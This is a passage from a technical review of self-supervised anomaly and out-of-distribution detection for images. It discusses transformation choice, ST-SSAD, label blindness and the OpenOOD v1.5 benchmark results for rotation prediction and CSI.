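For real classes, Yoo and colleagues measured the resemblance directly. They computed each image's features with a network trained on ImageNet, then compared sets of images by their maximum mean discrepancy, a distance that is smaller when two sets of features are more alike. Averaged over the four datasets, rotated images were closer to the anomalies than images from any other transformation, at 1.035 compared with 1.228 for untransformed normal images. On CIFAR-10, however, rotation did not bring images closer to the anomalies (0.267 for rotated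 images, 0.265 for untransformed ones), yet it was still the most helpful transformation for both detectors that have a baseline.

Other results also fit the explanation poorly:

- Images with pasted strips were the second closest to the anomalies on average (1.043), but training on them made DeepSAD worse. SimCLR's mixture of crops, blur and colour changes produced images further from the anomalies than untransformed ones (1.274), and it made DeepSAD better.
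- A poor match didn't always hurt. None of the 13 transformations made the denoising autoencoder significantly worse at detecting upside-down images or inverted colours. Flips, rotations and pasted strips all improved its detection of inverted colours, which they don't resemble.
- The best transformation depended on the detector. On the real classes of CIFAR-10, the geometric mixture was the best of the four in the table for the transformation classifier, but third for the denoising autoencoder, with only 62.1%.

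In one test with inverted colours, the denoising autoencoder reached 88.9% even though it had trained on flipped images. Its features for the anomalies lay between those of normal and flipped images. A stand-in may therefore only need to lie in roughly the right direction for the network to leave the anomalies outside the normal region. Sohn and colleagues' success with mirrored copies, which look entirely normal, suggests that resemblance to the anomalies isn't the only factor. Resemblance seems to explain the results well for defects and flipped digits, but only partly for rotation on natural photographs.

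### Tuning on unlabelled test data

If detection depends on how well the transformation matches the anomalies, a program could search for a good match. Yoo and colleagues' *DSV* (2023) scores trained detectors by how well their transformation seems to match the anomalies in unlabelled data, but it requires training a detector for every candidate setting. *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2023) presents ST-SSAD, which avoids this by adjusting the transformation while the detector trains.

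ST-SSAD needs a set of unlabelled images that contains some anomalies. If the transformed images resemble those anomalies, the normal and transformed images together should resemble the unlabelled set. Write z for the features of an unlabelled image, N for the number of such images, and μ_train and μ_T for the mean features of the normal training images and their transformed copies. The loss is

L = (1/2N) Σ_z [ ‖z − μ_train‖ + ‖z − μ_T‖ ].

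The published formula omits the division by N, but the paper's proof includes it. Before computing the loss, the program centres all the features and rescales them so that their average squared length is 1. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by shrinking every feature towards zero.

Suppose each image has a single feature, which is 0 for normal images and 2 for anomalies, and the unlabelled set has one of each. A transformation that moves normal images to 2 matches the anomaly and gives a loss of 1. One that overshoots to 4 gives 1.21, and one that changes nothing gives 1.15. As the shift grows from 0 to 2, the loss first rises to 1.22 and then falls, so a search that starts too close to 0 would end at a transformation that changes nothing. ST-SSAD reduces this risk by starting from four different settings and keeping the run whose anomaly scores vary the most.

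At each step, the program updates the detector and then moves the transformation's settings in the direction that lowers L. This works only if the transformation's output changes smoothly with the settings. Yoo and colleagues used rotation by any angle for house numbers, and for defects in MVTec-AD they designed a soft-edged dark patch with adjustable size, proportions and angle. The table compares ST-SSAD with the same transformations using settings redrawn at random on every pass through the data. The figures are averages of the published per-task AUROCs.

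| Anomalies | Random settings | ST-SSAD |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (18 pairs of digits) | 71.4% | 80.6% |
| Cable defects (8 types) | 71.8% | 70.3% |
| Carpet defects (5 types) | 66.5% | 57.5% |
| Grid defects (5 types) | 51.0% | 87.5% |
| Tile defects (5 types) | 82.5% | 74.7% |

The gain on house numbers is large and consistent, with ST-SSAD ahead on 16 of the 18 pairs. For 6s and 9s, it correctly chose a rotation of 180 degrees. The results on defects are much less convincing. ST-SSAD leads by 72.2% to 68.4% over all 23 types, but the whole lead comes from grid defects and isn't significant by the paper's own standard (p = 0.07). On carpet with metal contamination it scored 7.6%, so it nearly always ranked the contaminated carpet as more normal than clean carpet.

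Some of these failures come from the transformation itself. The patch can only darken an image, so no setting will imitate a bright oil stain on a tile. Yoo and colleagues still chose patches for defects and rotation for digits by hand, which is the kind of choice the audit criticised. *TSA on AutoPilot* (Deforce, Lee and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to time series and automated the choice of both the transformation type and its settings.

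### Access to the test data

The 2023 version of the paper tunes the transformation on the same unlabelled test images it uses to measure AUROC. In the 2025 version, Yoo and colleagues call these images validation data, but the results are the same. Akoglu and Yoo defend this as transductive learning, which means solving the problem for the data at hand instead of for all possible data. The tuning uses no labels, and many real tasks do begin with a complete collection to search, such as a database of medical claims.

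The defence is reasonable for such collections, but not for a camera that must raise an alarm at the first faulty part. The comparison with random settings is also uneven, since only ST-SSAD uses the test images. Each test set contained a single type of defect, which makes it easier to find a matching transformation than in a factory where several types occur together.

Rare anomalies are also a problem because L averages over all the unlabelled images, so a single anomaly among a thousand images has little influence on the loss. *Deep Transductive Outlier Detection* (2024) reports a similar limit for Doust, another detector that learns from unlabelled test data. Doust averaged 89% on a large benchmark, about 10% better than its 21 competitors, but very rare anomalies can reduce the benefit unless the dataset is large.

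Other researchers have tried to choose settings without test data. *Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data* (2023) compares detectors on artificial anomalies made with an image generator or CutPaste. This can work, but someone still has to decide which artificial anomalies are realistic. *AutoUAD* (Dai and Fan, 2025) compares a detector's scores on held-out normal data with its scores on random noise, and reports good results on 38 datasets. But noise is easy to detect, and a detector that separates it from photographs may still confuse cats with dogs. Akoglu and Yoo had found that most earlier measures of this kind were either no better than choosing at random or no better than an isolation forest with default settings.

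The problem that the audit described also affects anomaly detection on graphs (networks of linked items). Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, found that results depend heavily on the choice of self-supervised task and its settings. They criticise studies that use anomaly labels to make these choices.

### Choosing rotation in advance

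A researcher can have good reasons to choose rotation before seeing any anomalies. Before anyone used rotation prediction to detect anomalies, Gidaris and colleagues had argued that it teaches a network about objects. Yoo and colleagues concede in the ST-SSAD paper that prior knowledge can guide the choice.

The audit's results support rotation as a default for unfamiliar kinds of object. Over the 360 class pairs, rotation was the most helpful transformation for both the denoising autoencoder and DeepSAD. The ranking of transformations hardly changed when Yoo and colleagues repeated the autoencoder tests with 16 different network and training settings. Someone who decided in 2018 to use rotation for every dataset would have done well on average without hindsight.

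The default doesn't always help, even for objects with a clear orientation. On Fashion-MNIST, where nearly all the clothes face the same way, rotation gave DeepSAD no significant gain and upside-down flips made it worse. A researcher with only normal images also can't tell in advance how well a network will recognise rotations of the anomalies.

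## Label blindness (2025): new classes that look like known ones

A network trained to tell which way up a face is can probably do so as easily for an angry face as for a happy one. If all its training photographs show happy people, an angry face is an anomaly, but the network can learn the task without learning to distinguish expressions. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call this kind of failure label blindness. They prove that, under idealised conditions, a detector must fail if its training task is independent of the labels that define an anomaly. When they tested rotation networks on unfamiliar expressions, cars and dishes, the networks did about as well as guessing.

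### Keeping only what the task needs

The theorem measures information in bits. The entropy of a variable, H(y), is the uncertainty about its value, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 2 bits for a rotation chosen from four equally likely angles. The mutual information between y and z is the part of this uncertainty that disappears for someone who knows z:

I(y; z) = H(y) − H(y | z).

Suppose z reveals only whether an image is lying on its side. That rules out two of the four angles and leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so the mutual information is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If y and z are independent, it is zero.

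Here z stands for a representation, meaning the features that a network computes from an image x. It is sufficient for a task y if it keeps everything in the image that helps with the task, or formally if I(x; y | z) = 0. It is minimal if it keeps nothing else, so that one could compute it from any other sufficient representation. Yang and colleagues assume that training searches for a representation of this kind by minimising

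L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y),

where β sets how much information about the task is worth compared with the cost of storing information about the image. This view of training is called the information bottleneck. It is an idealisation, because the losses for rotation prediction and SimCLR reward success at the task but contain no explicit charge for extra information.

### The theorem in a two-bit example

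Suppose every image carries two independent bits. One is its orientation, upright or sideways, and the other is its colour, red or blue. All four combinations are equally common, and the task is to predict the orientation. With β = 2, the possible representations have these losses:

| What the representation keeps | I(x; z) | I(z; y) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Colour | 1 | 0 | 1 |
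| Orientation | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Both | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Keeping only the orientation gives the lowest loss. Recording the colour as well costs another bit and doesn't help with the task.

The theorem generalises this to any image made of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, where the task depends only on x₁. Every sufficient representation z that minimises L then satisfies I(x₂; z) = 0, so it contains no information about x₂. This is because all sufficient representations hold the same amount of information about the task, so their losses differ only in the storage term. For a network without randomness, that term is the entropy of z, and any information about x₂ makes it larger.

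An anomaly detector trains on a selection of images, which might change what it learns. Yang and colleagues therefore add a lemma that selecting images by x₂ gives no information about x₁. For example, if a researcher keeps only the red images, half of them are still upright. The corollary of the theorem and the lemma is that a representation trained on the selected images contains no information about x₂ or any label that depends only on x₂.

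Now suppose the red images are normal and the blue ones are anomalies. A detector that uses only orientation gives one score to upright images and another to sideways ones, whatever their colour. A random normal image and a random anomaly have the same orientation half the time, so their scores tie, and AUROC counts a tie as half. In the other pairs, one image is upright and one sideways, and the anomaly is equally likely to be either, so it scores higher in half of them. The AUROC is ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = 50%, whatever the two scores are.

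### How the network responds to unseen colours

The proof's step from training images to anomalies is weaker than it appears, because L depends only on the network's outputs for the training images. If those images are all red, a network could output one value for upright images, another for sideways images, and a third for anything blue. Its training loss would still be −1, the lowest possible, and it would detect every blue anomaly.

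The proofs exclude variables that never vary, but the problem remains for variables that do. If the training images are red and green, the network must treat those two colours alike, but its training doesn't determine how it responds to blue. The corollary must therefore also assume that the network ignores new values of x₂ just as it ignores familiar ones. This may often hold, but Golan and El-Yaniv's method works only when it doesn't, because it relies on a classifier behaving differently on unfamiliar inputs.

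### Nearly independent labels

In real images, the task and the labels are rarely completely independent. Yang and colleagues extend the argument with Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can predict a label from incomplete information. For a label y with K possible values,

H_b(e) + P(e) log₂(K − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y).

P(e) is the probability of a wrong prediction, and H_b(e) is the entropy of whether the prediction is wrong, −P(e) log₂ P(e) − (1 − P(e)) log₂(1 − P(e)).

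Suppose the label is either "normal" or "anomaly", and both are equally common. Then H(y) is 1 bit and the term with K − 1 vanishes. If the representation has no information about the label, the error rate is at least 50%. With 0.1 bits it is at least 31.6%, and with 0.5 bits at least 11%. A small amount of relevant information therefore still leaves a detector unreliable, which Yang and colleagues call approximate label blindness. The inequality gives only a lower bound on the error rate, so a detector can still do badly if the representation holds plenty of information about the anomalies but the detector doesn't use it.

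They also conclude from an earlier theorem by Federici and colleagues that no single unlabelled detector can work for every possible choice of labels. The theorem shows that for any representation that discards information, there is some label it cannot help predict. The conclusion is true but less damaging than it sounds, because some labels, such as the exact shade of one pixel, would never matter to anyone.

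### The adjacent OOD test

Most tests of unlabelled detectors take the anomalies from another dataset, and a detector can then succeed without knowing anything about the classes. To remove that help, Yang and colleagues randomly chose 25% of a dataset's classes as anomalies and trained on the other 75%. They call this adjacent OOD detection, and repeated it with three random splits of each dataset. They used:

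- **ICML Facial Expressions**, with about 36,000 photographs of faces showing seven expressions, such as anger, fear and surprise.
- **Stanford Cars**, with 16,185 photographs of 196 kinds of car. The classes are as specific as the 2012 BMW M3 coupe.
- **Food-101**, with 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes.

In the face dataset, a normal image and an anomaly may even show the same person. Yang and colleagues argue that a deployed system could encounter anomalies like these. A finite sample can always miss a class, and a medical dataset collected today can't include diseases that appear later.

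They reduced the images to 64 by 64 pixels and trained a ResNet-50 from scratch in three ways: with class labels, with SimCLR's contrastive loss, and with rotation prediction. For the two networks trained without labels, they measured Mahalanobis distance as in SSD. The table gives the mean AUROC, including results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from the paper's appendix.

| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
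|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class labels, MSP | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% | 85.3% | 78.3% |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0% | 52.7% | 64.4% | 77.6% | 70.2% |
| Rotation prediction, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6% | 50.7% | 50.7% | 71.1% | 47.9% |

Rotation prediction was at or slightly below chance on four of the five datasets. SimCLR did better on all five, but was barely above chance on cars. Scoring images by their distance to nearby training images instead changed none of the unlabelled results by more than 3.3 points. A diffusion model, which fills in masked parts of an image and compares them with the original, scored between 51.6% and 55.3% on faces, cars and food.

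The networks failed even though they could detect more obvious anomalies. When the anomalies were CIFAR images, SimCLR networks trained on faces, cars or food scored between 98.1% and 99.8%. Networks trained on faces could easily distinguish a photograph of a frog from a face, though they could hardly detect a new expression.

The classifier trained with labels did better but still poorly, with an FPR95 between 81% and 89% on faces, cars and food, where guessing would give 95%. Cars are especially hard here because there are only about 40 training images per class and many details that distinguish car models are lost at 64 by 64 pixels.

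The unlabelled methods did best on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its classes, such as airplanes and dogs, looking very different from one another. Results also varied widely with the choice of held-out classes. SimCLR's standard deviation was 8 points, so its 7.7-point deficit against the labelled classifier is uncertain.

Rotation prediction scores around 90% on one-class CIFAR-10, where the anomalies come from the same dataset as the normal images. The variety of the normal data probably explains much of the difference. A network trained only on horses may predict a truck's rotation poorly, but one trained on 75 kinds of object can probably predict rotation for some new kinds as well.

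### CLIPN and the meaning of "angry"

Yang and colleagues also tested CLIPN, which builds on a model trained on images and their captions. It needs the names of the known classes but no training on the normal images. Of the three scoring rules they tried, the best for cars and food reached 81.1% and 84.9%, above the labelled classifier, but scored only 44.2% on faces. Using MSP instead gave 76.5% on cars, 80.5% on food and 58.7% on faces.

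They attribute this to the captions in CLIPN's training data. Many captions give the make and model of a car, and the pictures of dishes resemble those in Food-101. But pictures captioned "angry" often contain no human face, and one shows a fist. The explanation is plausible, though it rests on a few example images. Under this explanation, CLIPN's success doesn't contradict the theorem, because its training included a kind of label.

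### Earlier tests with held-out classes

Yang and colleagues describe their test as new to OOD detection research, but others had held out classes before. Ahmed and Courville did so in 2019 with subsets of ImageNet, and also added rotation prediction to a labelled classifier. In one experiment, the anomaly was a single dog breed. For seven such breeds, adding rotation prediction raised the MSP detection score for four, including beagles and Salukis, and lowered it for three, but most of the changes were no larger than the variation between runs. Rotation prediction did little for this kind of anomaly even when the network also had labels.

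*Open-Set Recognition* (2021) introduced the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which tests for new classes while avoiding other differences between the images. It also found that classifiers that are more accurate on their known classes are generally better at detecting unknown ones. *SmoothOperator* (2026) still uses the benchmark, training on 98 of the classes in Stanford Cars and holding out the other 98. It also splits bird and aircraft classes this way. Yang and colleagues added a systematic test of detectors trained without labels under these conditions, and a theory of why they should fail.

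### Other explanations for the low scores

The theory may not be the right explanation for the results. A minimal representation for rotation prediction would hold only the 2 bits that specify the angle. If it treated new images the same way, a detector could not tell any upright images apart, including house numbers. But Sehwag and colleagues' rotation network, trained on CIFAR-10, detected house numbers easily, and Gidaris and colleagues used rotation features to classify objects fairly accurately. Real networks evidently keep much more than the minimum. The theorem therefore identifies information that the training task does not require, and experiments are needed to show how much of it networks lose.

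Yang and colleagues also measured only distances between features and left out the usual score for rotation detectors, which is how well the network recognises the rotations of a new image. This score probably wouldn't have worked on faces either, since it was close to chance in Sohn and colleagues' test with glasses, but it is unclear whether it would have worked on cars and food.

The changes used to produce SimCLR's two views may have put it at a disadvantage. Yang and colleagues included random rotation but don't state how large the turns were. Turns of a few degrees would probably matter little, but large ones would train the network to ignore orientation, which made SimCLR a worse detector in Tack and colleagues' experiments. The views also differed in colour, and some were grey, so training did little to make the network preserve information about a dish's colour. On the other hand,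 Yang and colleagues selected the version of each unlabelled network whose features worked best with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Such a classifier needs labels, so this step should have favoured the unlabelled methods.

A low AUROC doesn't prove that the information is missing, either. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) studied how networks respond to unfamiliar classes when some of their internal components are switched off. Across 19 tests on seven datasets, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of the anomalies identified them from these responses with AUROCs between 87% and 100%. No detector fitted only to normal data matched this classifier. When the unfamiliar class was newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 88.2% and the detectors between 51% and 60%.

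Those networks were trained with class labels, so the result doesn't show that rotation features contain information about expressions. A useful check would be to train a classifier on the frozen rotation features with examples of both known and new expressions. If that classifier also failed, label blindness would be a much more convincing explanation.

Balachandran also found that a mistake in building such a test can produce very low scores. One detector had an AUROC of 32.6% on office memos because the memos, which were meant to be the anomalies, were still in its training data. After Balachandran removed them and retrained the network, the score rose to 91.1%.

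### When labels help most

Du, Sun and Li (2024) had already studied a milder version of the question in *When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* They examined how much labels improve the features but did not try to prove that detection fails without labels.

They represent the training data as a graph in which each point is a view of an image, such as a crop or a blurred copy. Two views are connected more strongly if the same image is likely to produce both. Labels add connections between images of the same class. The main patterns of connection provide features for every view, which are the same ones a particular contrastive loss would learn. An anomaly gets its features from its connections to the normal images.

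Du and colleagues measure how well a linear classifier can separate the normal images from the anomalies using these features. In simplified form, they show that labels reduce an upper limit on its error by at least an amount proportional to

[1 + ‖A_new‖² (2N² − ‖A‖²)] ‖q‖².

Here N is the number of normal views, A holds the connections among them without labels, A_new holds the connections between anomalies and normal views, and q describes how strongly each normal view connects to the labelled classes. ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Since ‖A‖² is smaller than 2N², the expression grows as the anomalies connect more closely to the normal data.

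Labels should therefore help most with near-OOD anomalies. If the known classes are two breeds of cat and the anomaly is a third breed, features learned without labels may mix all three. A dog would probably stand out even without labels. In a simulation with three classes, labels reduced the classifier's error from 9% to zero for near anomalies. For far anomalies, the error was zero with or without labels. The theorem compares upper limits on the errors, so it doesn't guarantee that the errors themselves fall.

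Experiments with CIFAR-100 as the normal data agree with the prediction. Labels raised the linear classifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 85.9% to 89.0% when it trained on some of the anomalies, but made almost no difference on house numbers, where AUROC was already above 99.9%. When the classifier trained on unrelated outliers instead, labels raised its AUROC by 12.3 points on CIFAR-10, to 67.7%, and by 6.1 points for far-OOD anomalies.

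Du and colleagues obtained the 85.9% from contrastive features trained without labels, on the same pair of datasets where SSD's distance score reached only 69.6%. The networks and losses differ, but the gap suggests that such features can hold a good deal of information about new classes that a distance score does not capture. Detecting new classes may depend on a better score as well as better features.

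### Blind spots of labelled classifiers

Even with labels, a classifier can ignore features that it doesn't need to distinguish its own classes, as Winkens and colleagues had pointed out. *Position*, a 2025 paper subtitled *Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, gives the example of a classifier for cats and dogs, which may confidently misclassify an airplane that happens to have the features it uses to tell cats from dogs.

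In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) applied the label blindness argument to training images that are all of one broad kind, such as slides of colon tissue. A classifier can identify the type of tissue without recording that the image is a slide. They trained classifiers with labels on 11 such datasets, each time holding out a third of the classes. With the MSP score, a classifier trained on colon tissue flagged 38% of normal slides at the threshold that caught 95% of handwritten digits. The 53% in the paper's abstract is the average over all the unrelated datasets.

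On average across ten of the datasets, the MSP score reached 78.3% on held-out classes and 87.4% on unrelated images. Features from a large pretrained model did worse on held-out classes, at 65.1%, but better on unrelated images, at 99.6%. Yang and colleagues combined the two, using the pretrained features to reject unrelated images and the labelled classifier to examine the rest. With nearest-neighbour distances, the combination reached 99.2% on unrelated images and 75.8% on held-out classes, the latter slightly below the MSP score alone.

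Garg and Wang, in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection through the Lens of Model Generalization*, are more optimistic about training without labels. They argue that a classifier needs a consistent way of sorting images, but not necessarily one that matches human categories. They group images by self-supervised features, then train a classifier to predict the groups. On CIFAR-10, one group contained whole birds and another contained close-ups of birds' heads. Training on 20 such groups gave an AUROC of 95.4%, compared with 93.8% for the best network trained on the ten true classes.

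This shows that human labels aren't always necessary, but the main tests used anomalies from other datasets. The method is also limited by the features it starts from. If those features contain nothing about facial expressions, the groups won't reflect expressions, and the classifier trained on them will have no basis for detecting a new one.

Rotation prediction could in principle help a labelled classifier keep some of the features that its classes don't require. *Domain Feature Collapse* rejects this idea, partly because rotation may not suit some kinds of image. However, the only alternative loss Yang and colleagues tested was supervised contrastive learning, which trains on the same class labels as an ordinary classifier. Their experiments therefore don't show what adding rotation prediction would do.

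## OpenOOD v1.5: rotation prediction and CSI retested up to ImageNet-1K

OpenOOD v1.5, released in June 2023, is a much broader test of adding rotation prediction to a supervised classifier. Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 detectors under the same rules, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K as the normal data. Rotation prediction detected far-OOD images better than the MSP baseline on all four datasets, but it was clearly better at detecting near-OOD images only on CIFAR-10. CSI did badly on CIFAR-100 and needed too much compute for the group to test on ImageNet.

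### Why researchers needed a common benchmark

More than 100 papers on OOD detection had appeared in six years, according to OpenOOD's leaderboard page, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023). It was still unclear which methods worked, because the tests differed so much between papers. Zhang and colleagues charted the datasets used in over 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of anomalies for any given set of normal images.

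They also criticise researchers working on "OOD detection" and "open-set recognition" for comparing methods only within their own group, although the two tasks have essentially the same goal. Their other criticism is that some researchers trained or tuned their detectors on the test anomalies, as with ODIN, which makes the results too optimistic.

The benchmark's first version had a similar fault. It supplied outliers for methods that train on them, such as outlier exposure, but some of these outliers belonged to the same classes as the test anomalies. A detector could then learn to recognise the anomalies from labelled examples, as in ordinary supervised classification. Version 1.5 takes the outliers for training, validation and testing from separate classes.

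### Networks and test sets

The table shows the network and the anomalies for each training dataset.

| Training data | Network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), Textures, Places365 |
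| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SSB-hard contains 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet collection. iNaturalist contains photographs of wild species, and OpenImage-O contains images selected from Open Images, a large general collection. Zhang and colleagues average AUROC over the datasets in each group, so the small NINCO set counts as much as SSB-hard.

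OpenOOD v1.5 removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. It also left out the shrunken LSUN and Tiny ImageNet images in which Tack and colleagues had found resizing artefacts. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a detector that separates them can't rely much on differences in style.

OpenOOD provides a separate set of validation outliers for tuning the many detectors that have adjustable settings. For the CIFAR datasets, these are 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that the test doesn't use. For the ImageNet datasets, they are 1,763 images held out from OpenImage-O. Zhang and colleagues also used the validation images to decide which saved version of each trained network to test.

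This is much fairer than tuning on the test anomalies, but it still assumes the user has some real outliers, and the ones used here come from the same collections as some of the test images. Yoo and colleagues' objection about hindsight therefore still applies, though less strongly, since someone with only normal images couldn't tune a detector this way.

On the three smaller datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained each network for 100 passes through the data and repeated every experiment three times. They ran each method only once on ImageNet-1K. When a method needed special training, they used its developers' code and settings whenever possible.

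OpenOOD also has a "full-spectrum" test, which adds blurred, restyled and newly collected images of the known classes to the normal data. If dogs are a known class, for example, a detector should accept a blurry photo of a dog. On ImageNet-1K, most detectors lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC in this test, and MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8%. Rotation prediction might do well here, because it made classifiers more accurate on degraded images in the 2019 experiments, but the paper's table of training methods for the full-spectrum test covers only data augmentation.

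### Rotation prediction on four datasets

The rotation detector is Hendrycks and colleagues' two-headed network with its combined score, and the baseline is an ordinary classifier with MSP. Zhang and colleagues report these AUROCs:

| Training data | Near-OOD, MSP | Near-OOD, rotation | Far-OOD, MSP | Far-OOD, rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 92.68% | 90.73% | 96.62% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 76.43% | 77.76% | 88.40% |
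| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 81.59% | 90.13% | 92.56% |
| ImageNet-1K | 76.02% | 76.52% | 85.23% | 90.00% |

The CIFAR-10 results confirm the original finding. For near-OOD images, scores rise by 4.7 points on CIFAR-10 but fall by 3.8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.8 on ImageNet-200. These differences are several times larger than the variation between runs. The half-point gain on ImageNet-1K comes from a single run and may be due to chance.

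Rotation prediction does not get steadily worse as datasets get larger. The largest loss is on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images as CIFAR-10, at the same size, so neither image size nor the amount of data can explain why the two results differ so much.

The variety of CIFAR-100 is a more likely cause, as it probably was in Sehwag and colleagues' tests. Training on varied images can help a network recognise the rotations of unfamiliar objects too. This explanation isn't certain, because OpenOOD's near-OOD anomalies also differ between the two datasets. It also doesn't explain why the loss is smaller on ImageNet-200, which has twice as many classes as CIFAR-100.

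If the rotation head works equally well on normal images and anomalies, adding its loss to the class head's score can make detection worse. Suppose a normal image shows a butterfly at an odd angle. Its class prediction has a divergence of 2.0 from uniform, and its average rotation loss is 0.5. An anomaly shows an upright building, with a divergence of 1.7 and a rotation loss of 0.1. The class head alone ranks them correctly, with anomaly scores of −2.0 for the butterfly and −1.7 for the building. Adding the rotation losses gives −1.5 and −1.6, so the butterfly gets the higher anomaly score.

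The far-OOD gains range from 2.4 points on ImageNet-200 to 10.6 on CIFAR-100. Even on ImageNet-1K, rotation prediction closes almost a third of the gap between MSP and a perfect score. As in the 2019 tests, textures give the rotation head few cues, and training on animals and vehicles doesn't teach a network which way up a digit goes.

On CIFAR-100, rotation prediction scored 88.40% on far-OOD images, the best of any detector in the main comparison. Outlier exposure reached only 81.41%, although it trained on images from 597 additional classes. On near-OOD images, outlier exposure did better, scoring 88.30% against 76.43% for rotation prediction. Zhang and colleagues attribute that lead to the training outliers, which resemble Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. They conclude that training outliers help mainly when they resemble the test anomalies.

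The rotation task did little harm to ordinary classification accuracy, which was 1.2 points lower on CIFAR-100, identical on ImageNet-200 and slightly higher on the other two datasets.

### Detectors that need no retraining

MSP is a weak baseline for ImageNet because many other scores also work with an existing classifier. The three in the next table use the network's internal features. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before computing the class outputs. ASH removes a large share of the values in a late layer and simplifies the rest. The nearest-neighbour detector (KNN) measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. Each cell gives the near-OOD AUROC, then the far-OOD AUROC.

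| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 92.68% / 96.62% | 76.43% / 88.40% | 81.59% / 92.56% | 76.52% / 90.00% |
| KNN | 90.64% / 92.96% | 80.18% / 82.40% | 81.57% / 93.16% | 71.10% / 90.18% |
| ReAct | 87.11% / 90.42% | 80.77% / 80.39% | 81.87% / 92.31% | 77.38% / 93.67% |
| ASH | 75.27% / 78.49% | 78.20% / 80.58% | 82.38% / 93.90% | 78.17% / 95.74% |

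ASH, which needs no retraining, beats rotation prediction on ImageNet-1K by 1.7 points on near-OOD images and 5.7 on far-OOD images, but trails it on CIFAR-10 by more than 17 points on both kinds of image. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no single method wins everywhere. They write that methods that excel on small datasets, such as KNN and rotation prediction, "do not show clear advantage on large data sets".

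That judgement is fair. Of the 19 detectors that OpenOOD v1.5 applied to the existing ImageNet-1K classifier, seven beat rotation prediction on far-OOD images and five beat it on near-OOD images. One of those five, temperature scaling, only divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax, yet it reached 77.14%. Rotation prediction's small advantage over MSP on near-OOD images is therefore hardly worth the extra training.

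The validation outliers may have given some of these detectors an advantage. OpenOOD can automatically search for the settings that work best on the validation set, and ImageNet's validation outliers come from the same collection as one of its far-OOD test sets. Rotation prediction also benefited, through the choice of saved network, but its score has no comparable settings to tune. It is unclear how much of ASH's lead this advantage explains.

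Other methods that change the training also struggled on ImageNet-1K. Zhang and colleagues tested seven methods there that use no outliers, and rotation prediction was the best of them on near-OOD images. They suggest that such methods may need larger networks or longer training to succeed on large datasets. But this wouldn't explain why the methods were also weak on CIFAR-100, where none of the ten trained without outliers matched the best near-OOD result from an ordinary classifier, 81.05%. Zhang and colleagues also state that training methods excel on small datasets, but on CIFAR-100 this is true only for far-OOD images.

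Some changes to training did help on ImageNet-1K. AugMix, a data augmentation method that blends each training image with altered copies of itself, raised near-OOD AUROC from 76.02% to 77.49% with the MSP score. Combining AugMix with ASH gave 82.16%, the highest near-OOD result that Zhang and colleagues report for ImageNet-1K.

Rotation prediction is also slower at test time. Zhang and colleagues timed each detector on 200 ImageNet images and listed rotation prediction, ASH and KNN among the methods that could increase processing time by "orders of magnitude". Rotation prediction runs the network four times per image, which by itself should take about four times as long as a single run.

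### CSI on the CIFAR datasets

Zhang and colleagues report that, on CIFAR-10, CSI detected anomalies slightly better than an ordinary classifier with MSP but recognised the known classes less accurately. On CIFAR-100, it did much worse at both.

| Training data and method | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC | Class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, MSP | 88.03% | 90.73% | 95.06% |
| CIFAR-10, CSI | 89.51% | 92.00% | 91.16% |
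| CIFAR-100, MSP | 80.27% | 77.76% | 77.25% |
| CIFAR-100, CSI | 71.45% | 66.31% | 61.60% |

CSI also trailed plain rotation prediction in every comparison. The gap was 3.2 points on near-OOD images for CIFAR-10 and 22.1 points on far-OOD images for CIFAR-100. This is surprising because CSI includes rotation prediction and had clearly beaten it in Tack and colleagues' experiments.

*RankOOD* repeats these AUROCs and adds FPR95, which makes CSI look better on CIFAR-10 and no better on CIFAR-100. CSI's near-OOD FPR95 is 33.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.2% for MSP, and 70.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 54.8% for MSP. *RankOOD* and OpenOOD define the rate in opposite ways, so it is unclear which definition these figures follow.

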